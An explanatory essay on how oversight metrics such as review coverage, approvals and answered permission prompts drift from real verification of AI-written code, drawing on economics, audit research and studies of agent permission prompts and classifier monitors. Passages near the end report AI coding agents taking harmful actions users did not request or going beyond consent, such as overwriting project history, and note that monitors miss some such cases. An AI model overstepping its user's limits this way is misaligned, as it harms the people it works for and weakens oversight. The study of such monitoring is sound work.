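# Goodhart effects on metrics of human oversight of AI

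## What oversight metrics record and what they leave out

Organisations that hand work to AI systems usually have people check it, and they usually want proof of the checking. The proof tends to be an oversight metric, a number such as the share of outputs that a person reviewed or the count of approvals on file. The metric stands for verification, which is much harder to observe. Verification means that somebody examined the work closely enough to find an error if there was one. Once managers or regulators judge people by the metric, it can rise while verification falls. This is a Goodhart effect, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, in which a measure loses its link to what it stood for.

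A hypothetical software team, working under real rules, makes a product that handles card payments, and AI agents now write most of its code. Each change arrives as a pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues can comment on and approve. The team falls under PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, and has chosen to review its code manually. WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* reprints the standard's requirement for such teams: someone other than the author, with knowledge of secure coding, must review each change, and management must approve it before release. Stanford University's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews policy* also requires a second person, for the same reason. The team therefore turns on a setting that blocks any change without an approval, and when the assessor comes, it exports a list showing 1,000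 AI-written changes and 1,000 approvals.

The team's 100% is its coverage, the share of items with a record of human review. The manager's approval is a sign-off, a recorded statement by a named person that a check took place or that the result is acceptable. The assessor's visit is an audit, in which someone outside the team examines whether its procedures and records meet a stated standard. The list does not include the detection rate, the share of errors in reviewed items that the reviewer finds.

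The standard's stated objective is a review process that nobody can bypass and that is "effective at discovering security vulnerabilities". The assessor only verifies that reviews took place as the requirement describes, by reading the written procedures, examining evidence of changes and interviewing staff. A team whose reviewers missed every vulnerability last year could still pass if the right people did the reviewing and the right manager approved.

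### What counts as a review

Even a simple count like coverage depends on how its owner defines a review. According to its 2024 documentation, Scorecard, an automated tool that grades open-source projects on their security practices, looked at roughly the last 30 changes to a project. A change passed if it had an approval, or merely if someone other than its committer merged it. Reviews by bots, including AI-powered ones, did not count. A single unreviewed human change lowered the project's score by seven points out of ten, which gave projects a strong incentive to reach 100% coverage. The documentation notes that a reviewer may miss a flaw, collude with the author, or be the author using a second account.

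AI-written code raises the question of who counts as its author. According to *Review output from Copilot*, by the code-hosting platform GitHub, a developer who asks the Copilot agent for a change cannot supply the approval that a repository requires, so another reviewer has to approve it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that counts the AI reviewer's approval towards the required number. Where an administrator has switched it on, a full set of required approvals no longer implies that a person reviewed the change.

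These choices of definition can reverse a finding. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in public GitHub projects. For 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

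*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compares agent-written and human-written pull requests in repositories that had both. Some review was recorded for 71% of the 9,616 agent-written requests and 65% of the 5,574 human-written ones. Excluding requests that only AI tools reviewed, the figures drop to about 30% and 31%. About a quarter of the human comments on the agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent rather than scrutiny. The paper's "human review" category also combines detailed criticism with notes such as "lgtm" (looks good to me), because Duma and colleagues could not reliably separate evaluation from workflow chatter.

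### One error on its way through review

Suppose an agent has written a refund function for the payment team, and the function rounds the wrong way. Four things have to happen for review to remove this error.

For code review to correct an error, a reviewer first has to open the change, though most platforms accept an approval without any evidence that the reviewer scrolled through the file. The reviewer then has to notice the error, which requires reading the right lines and knowing what the function should do. The next step is to record the error, usually as a comment or a request for changes. If the reviewer just mentions it to a colleague or quietly corrects the line, the review page has no record of it. Finally, somebody has to fix the error, but the author may disagree, the release may be due that afternoon, or the fix may be wrong.

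A reviewer who carefully reads a sound code change and a reviewer who approves a change without opening its faulty refund function can both leave an approval with no comments. The records alone don't show which reviewer read the code, and most metrics in common use have the same limitation.

| Metric | What it counts | Step it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Items with an approval or other trace of review | Opening, by presumption |
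| Sign-offs | Statements by named people | None directly; the statement is the evidence |
| Approval rate | Share of reviewed items that reviewers accept | Noticing, mixed with how many errors there were |
| Comments | Written remarks on a change | Recording |
| Override rate | Share of AI recommendations that reviewers change or reject | Noticing and acting, mixed with how many errors there were |
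| Audits passed | Assessors' verdicts on procedures and records | The paperwork of the other steps |
| Detection rate | Errors found, out of errors present in reviewed items | Noticing |

The last row matters most for verification, and ordinary review records do not contain it. They list the errors found, but the errors present also include those everybody missed. To estimate the rate, someone has to know beforehand where some of the errors are, or examine the same work again.

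Measures from different rows can diverge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed pull requests from leading open-source AI projects and counted a request as reviewed if at least one human other than its author had formally reviewed it. For changes without detectable AI use, the review rate was about 80% in both early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of their earlier level. Someone tracking only coverage would have missed this decline. The decline does not necessarily mean that reviewers were missing more errors, because contributors were submitting far more code and the number of comments is a poor proxy for the number of errors detected. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures as prompts for investigation, and warn that a stable metric is not evidence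 of good comprehension and that a change in the metric does not prove comprehension is poor.

### How many errors review removes

The four steps fit into a short formula. Let N be the number of items, q the share of them that contain an error (one each, for simplicity), c the coverage, d the detection rate and a the share of found errors that somebody acts on. Then

errors removed = N × q × c × d × a

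Coverage is one of five factors. The factors d and a correspond closely to the conditions for error detection by human overseers that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set in *Keeping an Eye on AI*: how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work.

Here is an invented example. The payment team merges 1,000 AI-written changes in a quarter, and 5% of them contain an error, which makes 50 errors. At first reviewers look at 60% of the changes, find 70% of the errors in what they look at, and get 95% of those fixed:

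1,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 20 errors removed

Management then sets a target of 100% coverage. The reviewers meet it, but they now skim, and the detection rate drops to 20% (why effort shifts like this is a separate matter):

1,000 × 0.05 × 1.00 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 9.5 errors removed

Review now removes 9 or 10 of the 50 errors, down from 20, while the figure the team reports has risen from 60% to 100%.

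The target could have improved on the old arrangement. With full coverage, the team breaks even at a detection rate of 42% and does better at any higher rate. But the coverage figure doesn't show whether the team's detection rate is above or below 42%.

The approval rate would not help either. If reviewers reject exactly the changes in which they find an error, they approve 96.5% of what they review before the target is introduced and 99% after it. A manager could take the rise as a sign that the agents had improved, because the approval rate would also reach 99% if the error rate fell from 5% to about 1.4% and reviewers still caught the same share of errors.

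The formula favors full coverage by assuming that errors are evenly distributed, so that 60% of the changes contain 60% of the errors. But reviewers who can choose will often start with the changes that look risky. If the 600 changes they picked had contained 40 of the 50 errors, the old practice would have removed about 27 errors, roughly 17 more than full coverage.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

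In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In the example, the regularity is whatever relation used to hold between the number of changes reviewed and the number of errors removed.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had independently developed a similar idea, in versions dating back to 1969, though the usual citation is a 1976 paper. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell illustrated this with school testing, where scores that become the goal of teaching stop being a good guide to what pupils know and also make the teaching worse.

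The short version of Goodhart's law that most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern built on a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin, which turned Goodhart's remark about money into a general rule about accountability.

The three statements make different claims. Goodhart's sentence is about the number, which stops carrying the information it used to carry. Campbell's law adds damage to the activity itself, which is more serious for oversight because the payment team in the example ends up with about ten more errors in its product as well as a misleading report. Strathern's wording is the easiest to remember but the least careful, because it drops Goodhart's hedge, "tend to". The 42% threshold shows why the hedge is needed. A coverage target does harm by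 lowering the detection rate, and how far that rate falls is an empirical question. Goodhart effects can also occur without cheating. Gaming, which means deliberately raising a metric without improving what it stands for, is one cause, but every reviewer in the example might sincerely believe that a skim was a review.

### Why organisations want the figures anyway

A reviewer's attention is hard to observe. To know whether a colleague read a change properly, a manager would more or less have to read it too, which would duplicate the review. Counting approvals takes no extra work because the platform logs them.

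Review time is also scarce. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the bottleneck figure deserves some caution. However, half of the respondents also said pull requests per developer had risen by at least a quarter since they adopted AI tools.

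Some teams no longer try to maximise human review. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, considers whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong with a change and which check should catch it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains that the team tries to keep human approvals, human comments and waiting time low, and watches the rates of reverted changes and incidents to see whether it has cut too far. Between June and September 2026, its merged pull requests more than doubled while the share that engineers had to revert fell by more than 40%. Tracking reverts and incidents is closer to the standard of Gaube and colleagues, who judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. It is still a partial measure, because a revert only happens after somebody notices a problem, so a change with an undiscovered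 security hole counts as a success.

The payment team could not easily copy this. Its assessor wants evidence that a second person reviewed each change, its customers want the same assurance before they sign a contract, and the law in some fields requires human oversight. Outsiders checking any of these requirements need something they can inspect now without reading the code. The team can show them a list of 1,000 approvals on the day of the audit, whereas prevented harm takes longer to show up and is hard to attribute.

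## Why effort moves from checking to the figure

In the payment team's example, the detection rate fell from 70% to 20% after management set a target of 100% coverage. Several things could cause a fall like that. The reviewers might be doing whatever earns them credit. The managers might have come to believe that coverage is the same thing as oversight. Or the team might have replaced a careful review contractor with a quicker one whose figures looked better, without any individual changing how they work. The dashboard shows 100% in every case, but the causes need different remedies. Dropping a bonus for coverage should help if reviewers were chasing the bonus, but may do little if their managers equate coverage with oversight.

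### A reviewer with two tasks

Economists usually approach the chase for credit with a principal-agent model, in which a principal (here the manager) pays an agent (the reviewer) whose effort the principal cannot fully observe. Most earlier versions gave the agent a single task, so stronger incentives simply produced more work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks and showed that pay then also steers attention among them. One of their examples was teaching, where tests can measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. The same model fits review:

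- t₁ is the time a reviewer spends on work that the metric records, such as opening changes and entering approvals.
- t₂ is the time spent on verification, which the metric does not record.
- B(t₁, t₂) is the value of the work to the manager.
- C(t₁, t₂) is its personal cost to the reviewer, in tiredness and boredom.
- x = t₁ + ε is the metric, where ε is random noise with variance σ².
- αx + β is the reviewer's pay, a fixed part β plus a reward α for each unit of the metric.

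In a software team, α can stand for anything that depends on the figure, such as a good appraisal or a release that goes out on time, but it is rarely a literal bonus.

The reviewer picks the hours that maximise expected pay minus personal cost, which means

∂C/∂t₁ = α and ∂C/∂t₂ = 0.

The reviewer keeps entering approvals until the burden of another hour equals the reward for it, but keeps checking only as long as checking is worth doing for its own sake. If time spent on approvals makes further checking more of a burden, the two tasks are substitutes, and a higher α draws time away from checking. This is normally the case for anyone with a limited working week.

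An invented case shows the size the effect can have. Let the personal cost be

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂,

where the last two terms stand for the satisfaction of doing the job, and the term ½t₁t₂ makes the tasks compete. Suppose an hour of checking is worth four times as much to the manager as an hour of visible work, so that B = t₁ + 4t₂. Solving the two conditions for three levels of reward gives:

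| Reward α | Visible work (hours a week) | Checking (hours a week) | Value to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The metric triples and the value falls by 40%. The reviewer also works 12 hours instead of 8, so a manager would see somebody working harder. In the errors-removed formula, coverage rises while the detection rate falls.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the reward that a well-informed manager would choose:

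α* = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Subscripts on B and C are derivatives, so B₂ is the value of another hour of checking, and r measures the reviewer's dislike of risk. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the checking lost for each extra hour of visible work, which is half an hour in the example. The numerator is the value a visible hour adds minus the value of the checking it displaces, or 1 − 4 × ½ = −1. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, the denominator is 1 and the best reward is negative, so in theory the manager should pay reviewers to approve less. In practice, a reviewer could collect that money without effort by leaving changes unapproved. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that in such cases the best available incentive can be zero, even when the metric contains no noise.

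Their best-known result assumes that the two tasks draw on one pool of attention, so that the cost depends only on t₁ + t₂, and that the work is worthless without the unmeasured part. With any positive α, the worker then puts all their attention into the measured task, and the value drops to zero. With α = 0, the worker still puts in some hours, because people don't find all work unpleasant, and is willing to divide them as the manager asks, so a fixed wage is better. The paper's example is a home-remodelling contract, which seldom includes a bonus for finishing on time because the homeowner can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities that compete with it become harder to measure.

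That conclusion depends on workers doing some of the unmeasured task unprompted, an assumption Holmstrom and Milgrom make explicitly in their example of teachers. A reviewer who gets no satisfaction from finding errors will not find many on a fixed wage either, so weak incentives would not protect that work. The evidence in the paper is also indirect. For instance, fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. This fits the model because the franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and has a reason to look after it.

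In this model, rewarding visible work can also increase checking if visible work makes checking easier. The tasks are then complements, and C₁₂ is negative. This could happen if the metric counted written explanations of what a change does, since someone who has just worked that out is well placed to notice a mistake. If the interaction term in the example changes sign and the satisfaction terms fall from 6 to 2, the reviewer again starts with four hours each of visible work and checking. A reward of 3 then raises visible work to 8 hours and checking to 6, and the value rises from 20 to 32. Whether a target harms verification therefore depends heavily on what it counts.

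### Credit in the wrong places

Effort can also be misdirected within a single task. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that contracts whose payoff does not depend on the principal's objective generally fail to give the right incentives, even when the agent is indifferent to risk. How badly they fail depends on how the measure relates to the objective. In Baker's model, the agent knows more about the circumstances than the principal does and uses that knowledge to put effort where it raises the measure.

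Reviewers usually have this sort of knowledge, since they can tell a change to a button label from a change to the refund logic. Suppose half the changes are routine and half are risky, and each extra unit of attention is worth 1 on a routine change and 9 on a risky one. The metric counts approvals, and attention yields three times as many approvals on routine changes as on risky ones. If e units of attention cost the reviewer ½e², a reviewer who gets α per approval puts 3α into each routine change and α into each risky one. The best α is 1.2, which gives an average value of 3.6 per change, net of the cost of attention. If the reviewer instead matched attention to its value, putting 1 into each routine change and 9 into each risky one, the average would be 20.5.

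These numbers are also invented, but they show that accuracy and usefulness as an incentive are different properties, which people often confuse. The approval count in this example is perfectly accurate but nearly useless as an incentive, because it gives too much credit for the wrong changes. Collecting more precise data on approvals would not help. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that Baker's problem has the same mathematical form as theirs, with attention to risky changes and attention to routine changes taking the place of two tasks.

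Neither model requires dishonesty. Holmstrom and Milgrom do mention a case of gaming, in which a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve a performance rating. But teachers who drop creative writing to drill what the test covers are responding to the same incentive, and many of them would say they were doing their job.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

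The economic models explain how people respond to a given reward, but a metric can also fail when nobody responds to it. The most widely used classification, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), covers both situations. It distinguishes four variants, which often occur together.

The regressional variant arises from statistics alone. Any imperfect proxy equals the goal plus noise, M = G + noise, so selecting the highest values of M selects for luck as well as real quality. Suppose a company ranks its reviewers by the number of useful comments they leave, and that true care and luck vary equally between them, both following a bell curve. Reviewers who score 20 points above the average will then be, on average, only 10 points above it in care. The top scorers will therefore tend to score lower next quarter, even if they are just as careful.

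The extremal variant occurs when pressure on the metric pushes it into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, among reviewers who handle between 5 and 15 changes a day, the busier ones may also find more errors. A reviewer who handles 100 changes a day has no time to read any of them, so the pattern from the normal range can't be used to predict how many errors that reviewer will find. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than the gauge can withstand.

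In the causal variant, the person in charge breaks the relationship by acting on it. Suppose changes with two approvals cause fewer incidents because careful developers ask for a second opinion. If a manager notices only that these changes cause fewer incidents and makes two approvals compulsory, every change will have two, and the number will no longer separate careful developers from careless ones. This happens without anyone cheating, and the manager may have read the old data correctly but wrongly assumed that the approvals themselves prevented incidents.

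The adversarial variant involves other people with goals of their own. A developer who needs quick approvals could agree with a colleague to approve each other's changes without reviewing them. Manheim and Garrabrant classify responses to incentives as adversarial and call them cobra effects, after a (possibly untrue) story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. They write the agent's new goal as the old goal plus the regulator's metric. The reviewer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model has a goal of this form, adding αx to whatever satisfaction the job already gave. The model therefore belongs in this variant, though it covers honest shifts of attention as well as fraud.

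The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use, and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force for oversight. Regression to the mean makes a figure look better than the checking behind it, but it does not make anyone check less. It still matters because a manager who overlooks it may suspect reviewers of cheating when they were merely lucky last year.

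The damage done by optimising a metric hard also depends on how the gap between the metric and the goal is distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution determines which form occurs, with the strong form more likely when the tail is long, meaning that very large gaps are not too rare. The gap for comment counts probably has a long tail, since a reviewer with a script can produce a thousand comments in the time it takes to write a thoughtful one.

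### Managers who believe the figure

In the cases so far, somebody always knew the difference between the figure and the checking, even if they had no reason to act on it. In surrogation, that knowledge fades. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler coined the term for managers who behave as though a measure were the thing it represents. For example, a manager whose task is to raise customer satisfaction starts to believe that the survey score *is* customer satisfaction.

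*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. They compared people paid on a single measure of a strategic goal with people paid on several measures of the same goal, and looked at whether their decisions served the goal or the measure. Surrogation was more common with a single measure. It differed from ordinary self-interest because it outlasted the incentive. Participants kept favouring the measure after the reward ended, even when doing so meant giving up money. In the multitask model, a reviewer whose α drops to zero immediately returns to four hours of checking, but a reviewer who has surrogated may not, because they don't think anything was missing.

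Choi and colleagues explain the effect by attribute substitution, an idea from the psychology of judgment. People faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing. This happens when the real quantity is hard to assess, a substitute is readily available, and the person does not consciously reject the substitute. Oversight of AI work almost inherently meets the first two conditions, because ordinary records do not contain the detection rate, while the dashboard shows coverage.

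Later work suggests that this shift doesn't require a financial incentive. Paul Black and colleagues found in *Surrogation Fundamentals* (2021) that giving managers a measure can be enough to cause it, even after telling them that the measure counts no more towards their pay than the others. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* reports a brain-imaging experiment in which phrases about measures produced activity more like that for concrete words, while phrases about strategy produced activity more like that for abstract words. This fits the idea that a number is easier to hold in mind than a purpose, but it is very indirect evidence of what an engineering manager does with a coverage report.

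Gaming and surrogation can also reinforce each other. Jeremiah Bentley, in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation through Narrative Reporting* (2019), found that paying people on one measure first led them to distort their decisions, and that the distortion then changed what they believed about the measure's effect on the outcome. Bentley suggests they may have changed their beliefs to reduce the discomfort of acting against their own views. Letting them explain their decisions in words reduced both the distortion and the surrogation. If the same thing happens in review, a team that knowingly starts approving unread changes under deadline pressure could within a year believe that approving a change amounts to reviewing it.

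Who chose the goal also seems to matter. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), people who had helped select a strategy surrogated less, but taking part only in the deliberation did not have the same effect. The payment team may therefore be more prone to surrogation, because it adopted review to meet a card-industry standard and its reviewers never selected the goal. They may not agree on what the goal is, either. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats unclear or conflicting goals as a separate source of metric failure and a key cause of surrogation. "Human oversight" can mean finding errors, having somebody to hold responsible or satisfying an assessor. A coverage figure works quite well for satisfying an assessor, which makes it easier to forget that it was supposed to help find errors.

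Surrogation is sometimes deliberate. In a field study of 27 executives and middle managers, Jeff Reinking and colleagues found that executives design dashboards to get staff to treat the measures as the strategy, and that this could produce good results when the measures were good. That condition is hard to meet for oversight metrics, because the common ones record so little of the verification itself.

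### Selection among teams and vendors

Figures can also become a less accurate measure of checking without any individual changing their behaviour, simply because organisations with good figures survive more often. Manheim gives an example from education. Students who take easier classes get higher grades, so a college that selects on grades may end up with students who care more about grades than about learning, even if no student changes their behaviour.

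In a hypothetical market, 100 firms sell human review of AI output. Half of them check carefully and find 70% of errors. The other half skim and find 20%. Clients see only turnaround and coverage, and each quarter they drop every firm that misses its targets for these. Careful firms meet the targets 60% of the time, and firms that skim meet them 90% of the time. After four quarters, about 6 careful firms and 33 that skim remain, and the average detection rate has fallen from 45% to about 28%. An investigator who interviewed the remaining firms would find no gaming and no change of policy, and some of the firms might not know about the errors they miss.

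Manheim and Garrabrant mention this process only in passing, as evolutionary selection, in which each generation of states grows out of those selected from the last. It would go faster if new firms copied the survivors, or if companies promoted the managers with the best coverage figures and had them train the next ones. But the argument rests on assumptions, and two of them could easily fail. Careful firms might be better organised and hit their targets more often than quick ones, and clients might hear about missed errors some other way and drop the firms responsible. Where errors come to light quickly, selection could even favour careful checking.

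Selection also explains why replacing dishonest staff may achieve little. The clients in the example could recruit only honest people and still lose most of the careful firms within a year.

### Do targets always corrupt?

A quick reading of the theory suggests that any target on a partial measure will do damage. The best-known test of that idea comes from English hospitals. In the early 2000s, Tony Blair's government set waiting-time targets for the National Health Service, including a four-hour limit in accident and emergency departments. It published star ratings for hospitals, and managers of hospitals that did badly could lose their jobs.

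Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined this regime in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). Reported performance improved a great deal, with the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments falling from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in spring 2004. Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could deal with them within four hours of bringing them in. One eye hospital met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, which the target did not cover, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The eye hospital is a plain example of the multitask model, with new appointments as t₁ and follow-ups as t₂. Hood also wrote about the Blair government's targets in "Gaming in Targetworld" (2006). In its account of that article,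 Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* (2019) notes that the targets had consequences for individual public servants.

In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman used hospital statistics to test whether the four-hour waiting-time target led to gaming or to effort substitution, meaning less effort on things the target left out. They found large improvements in waiting times and no evidence of either kind of harm.

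These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bevan and Hood show that gaming happened in particular places, sometimes with terrible results, and say that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was real. Kelman and Friedman show that gaming was not large or common enough to appear in figures for hospitals generally. Two dozen patients who went blind at one hospital would hardly change a national average. In addition, the eye hospital's target was for outpatient appointments, whereas Kelman and Friedman studied emergency departments.

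A later study, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018) by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, found both distortion and benefit. It estimated that the four-hour target cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. The target also changed medical decisions, and doctors admitted more patients to expensive hospital beds. Yet deaths among the affected patients fell by 14%, apparently because of the shorter waits.

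Several features of emergency care may have limited the harm. Patients want short waits, so even a hospital that cared only about the target produced something of value. Much of what shortens waits, such as faster blood tests and free beds on the wards, also helps patients already being treated, so the measured and unmeasured work were partly complements. Health spending was rising quickly in those years, so hospitals did not have to divert all the effort they put into the target from other work. Hospitals also record deaths regardless of any waiting target, so outsiders had a way to notice if care was getting worse.

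Experiments on piece rates, which pay workers for each unit they produce, suggest that the shift of effort to the figure also depends on whether workers believe quality can be checked. In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) found that piece rates could raise quality as well as quantity, contrary to the simple multitask prediction. Their explanation is that workers did not know how closely the employer could monitor them, and took the choice of a piece rate as a sign that the employer could check quality. A new coverage target might have a similar effect for a while. Reviewers who suspect that someone will check their work have a reason to read properly, but that reason presumably weakens as months pass without a check.

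The payment team has few of these advantages. Nobody wants approvals for their own sake the way a patient wants to see a doctor. Reviewers' hours are limited while the agents keep producing more code, so reviewers can only get to the last unreviewed changes by spending less time on all the others. A missed vulnerability in the refund function, unlike a death in a hospital, may go unrecorded for years.

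## Coverage targets and shallow review

Some systems produce complete coverage by design. Before running a command or changing a file, AI agents that work on a developer's computer often show a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse the action. The agent can't continue without an answer, so a manager who measured coverage by counting answered prompts would always report 100%.

### One dangerous command per session

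Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully users check permission prompts before answering them. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

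Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow an action. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, and did equally well in long sessions.

The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. A team that used both the classifier and a human prompt for every command would therefore have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

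In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands, so most of those approvals are probably right. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. A plan is easier to compare with the user's request than a line of shell code is. Users often reject a plan simply because they want something different, though, so the 39% is not a rate of detected errors.

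The 13.6% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, but the study's setting is a bigger problem than its sample size. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do any harm. Developers running an agent on their own projects have more reason to read the prompts. On the other hand, knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful than usual. The drop from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that reached 50 may have included a larger share of testers who never read them.

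Anthropic also had a product change to justify, since it was about to make the classifier the default. It reports that business customers who adopt the classifier ship about 25% more pull requests. The dangerous commands in the study were obvious, which favours a classifier built to recognise them. But even if developers at work caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

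### Rules that make the prompts disappear

Many Claude Code users stop permission prompts from appearing by writing allow-rules, which approve a whole class of commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command at all. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

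Rules that approve commands automatically don't lower coverage if coverage means the share of prompts that a person answered. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands in a day and the user's rules approve 180 of them. The user answers prompts for the other 20, which is 100% of the prompts but 10% of the commands.

### Replacing the prompt

In response, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Auto mode sends actions to the classifier instead of asking the user to approve each one. The classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow-rules, so the classifier checks commands that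 users had exempted from review.

The change cuts human coverage of individual actions from a nominal 100% to very little. In the test, it would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 13.6% to 89%. Evidence from real sessions also favors the change, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people who had opted into auto mode may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

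The classifier does less well on subtler cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, someone who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so asking them should help here. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

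Another option is to improve the approval prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions one at a time cannot reveal a harmful sequence of permitted steps. It proposes prompts that restate what the user wanted, tie the approval to the exact action, and state the combined consequence. This would make each prompt more useful, but it would not give users more time or energy to read it. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or busy they are.

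Better prompts would therefore probably have to be rarer too, and a model can select which actions need one. For a user study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had a model sort 18 agent actions in advance. The model allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. Someone who gets ten prompts, seven of them about real problems, has a much better reason to read them than someone who gets hundreds of routine ones.

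### Coverage and defects before AI agents

Code review is slower and more deliberate than answering a prompt, so coverage might be more informative there. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, using four releases of three open-source software projects (Qt, VTK and ITK). They counted the defects that developers fixed in each component in the six months after a release, then estimated how that number varied with coverage, allowing for factors such as component size and earlier defects.

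Higher coverage tended to go with fewer defects, but it added significant explanatory power in only two of the four releases. For a typical component of Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted at least one defect if coverage was below 60% and none if it was higher. The payment team's move from 60% to 100% would not have changed that prediction.

In the same release, 222 of the 254 components with defects had full coverage. This sounds damning, but most components without defects had full coverage too. A fairer comparison, worked out from the paper's counts, is how often fully reviewed components had defects and how often the others did:

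| Release | Fully reviewed components with defects | Other components with defects |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

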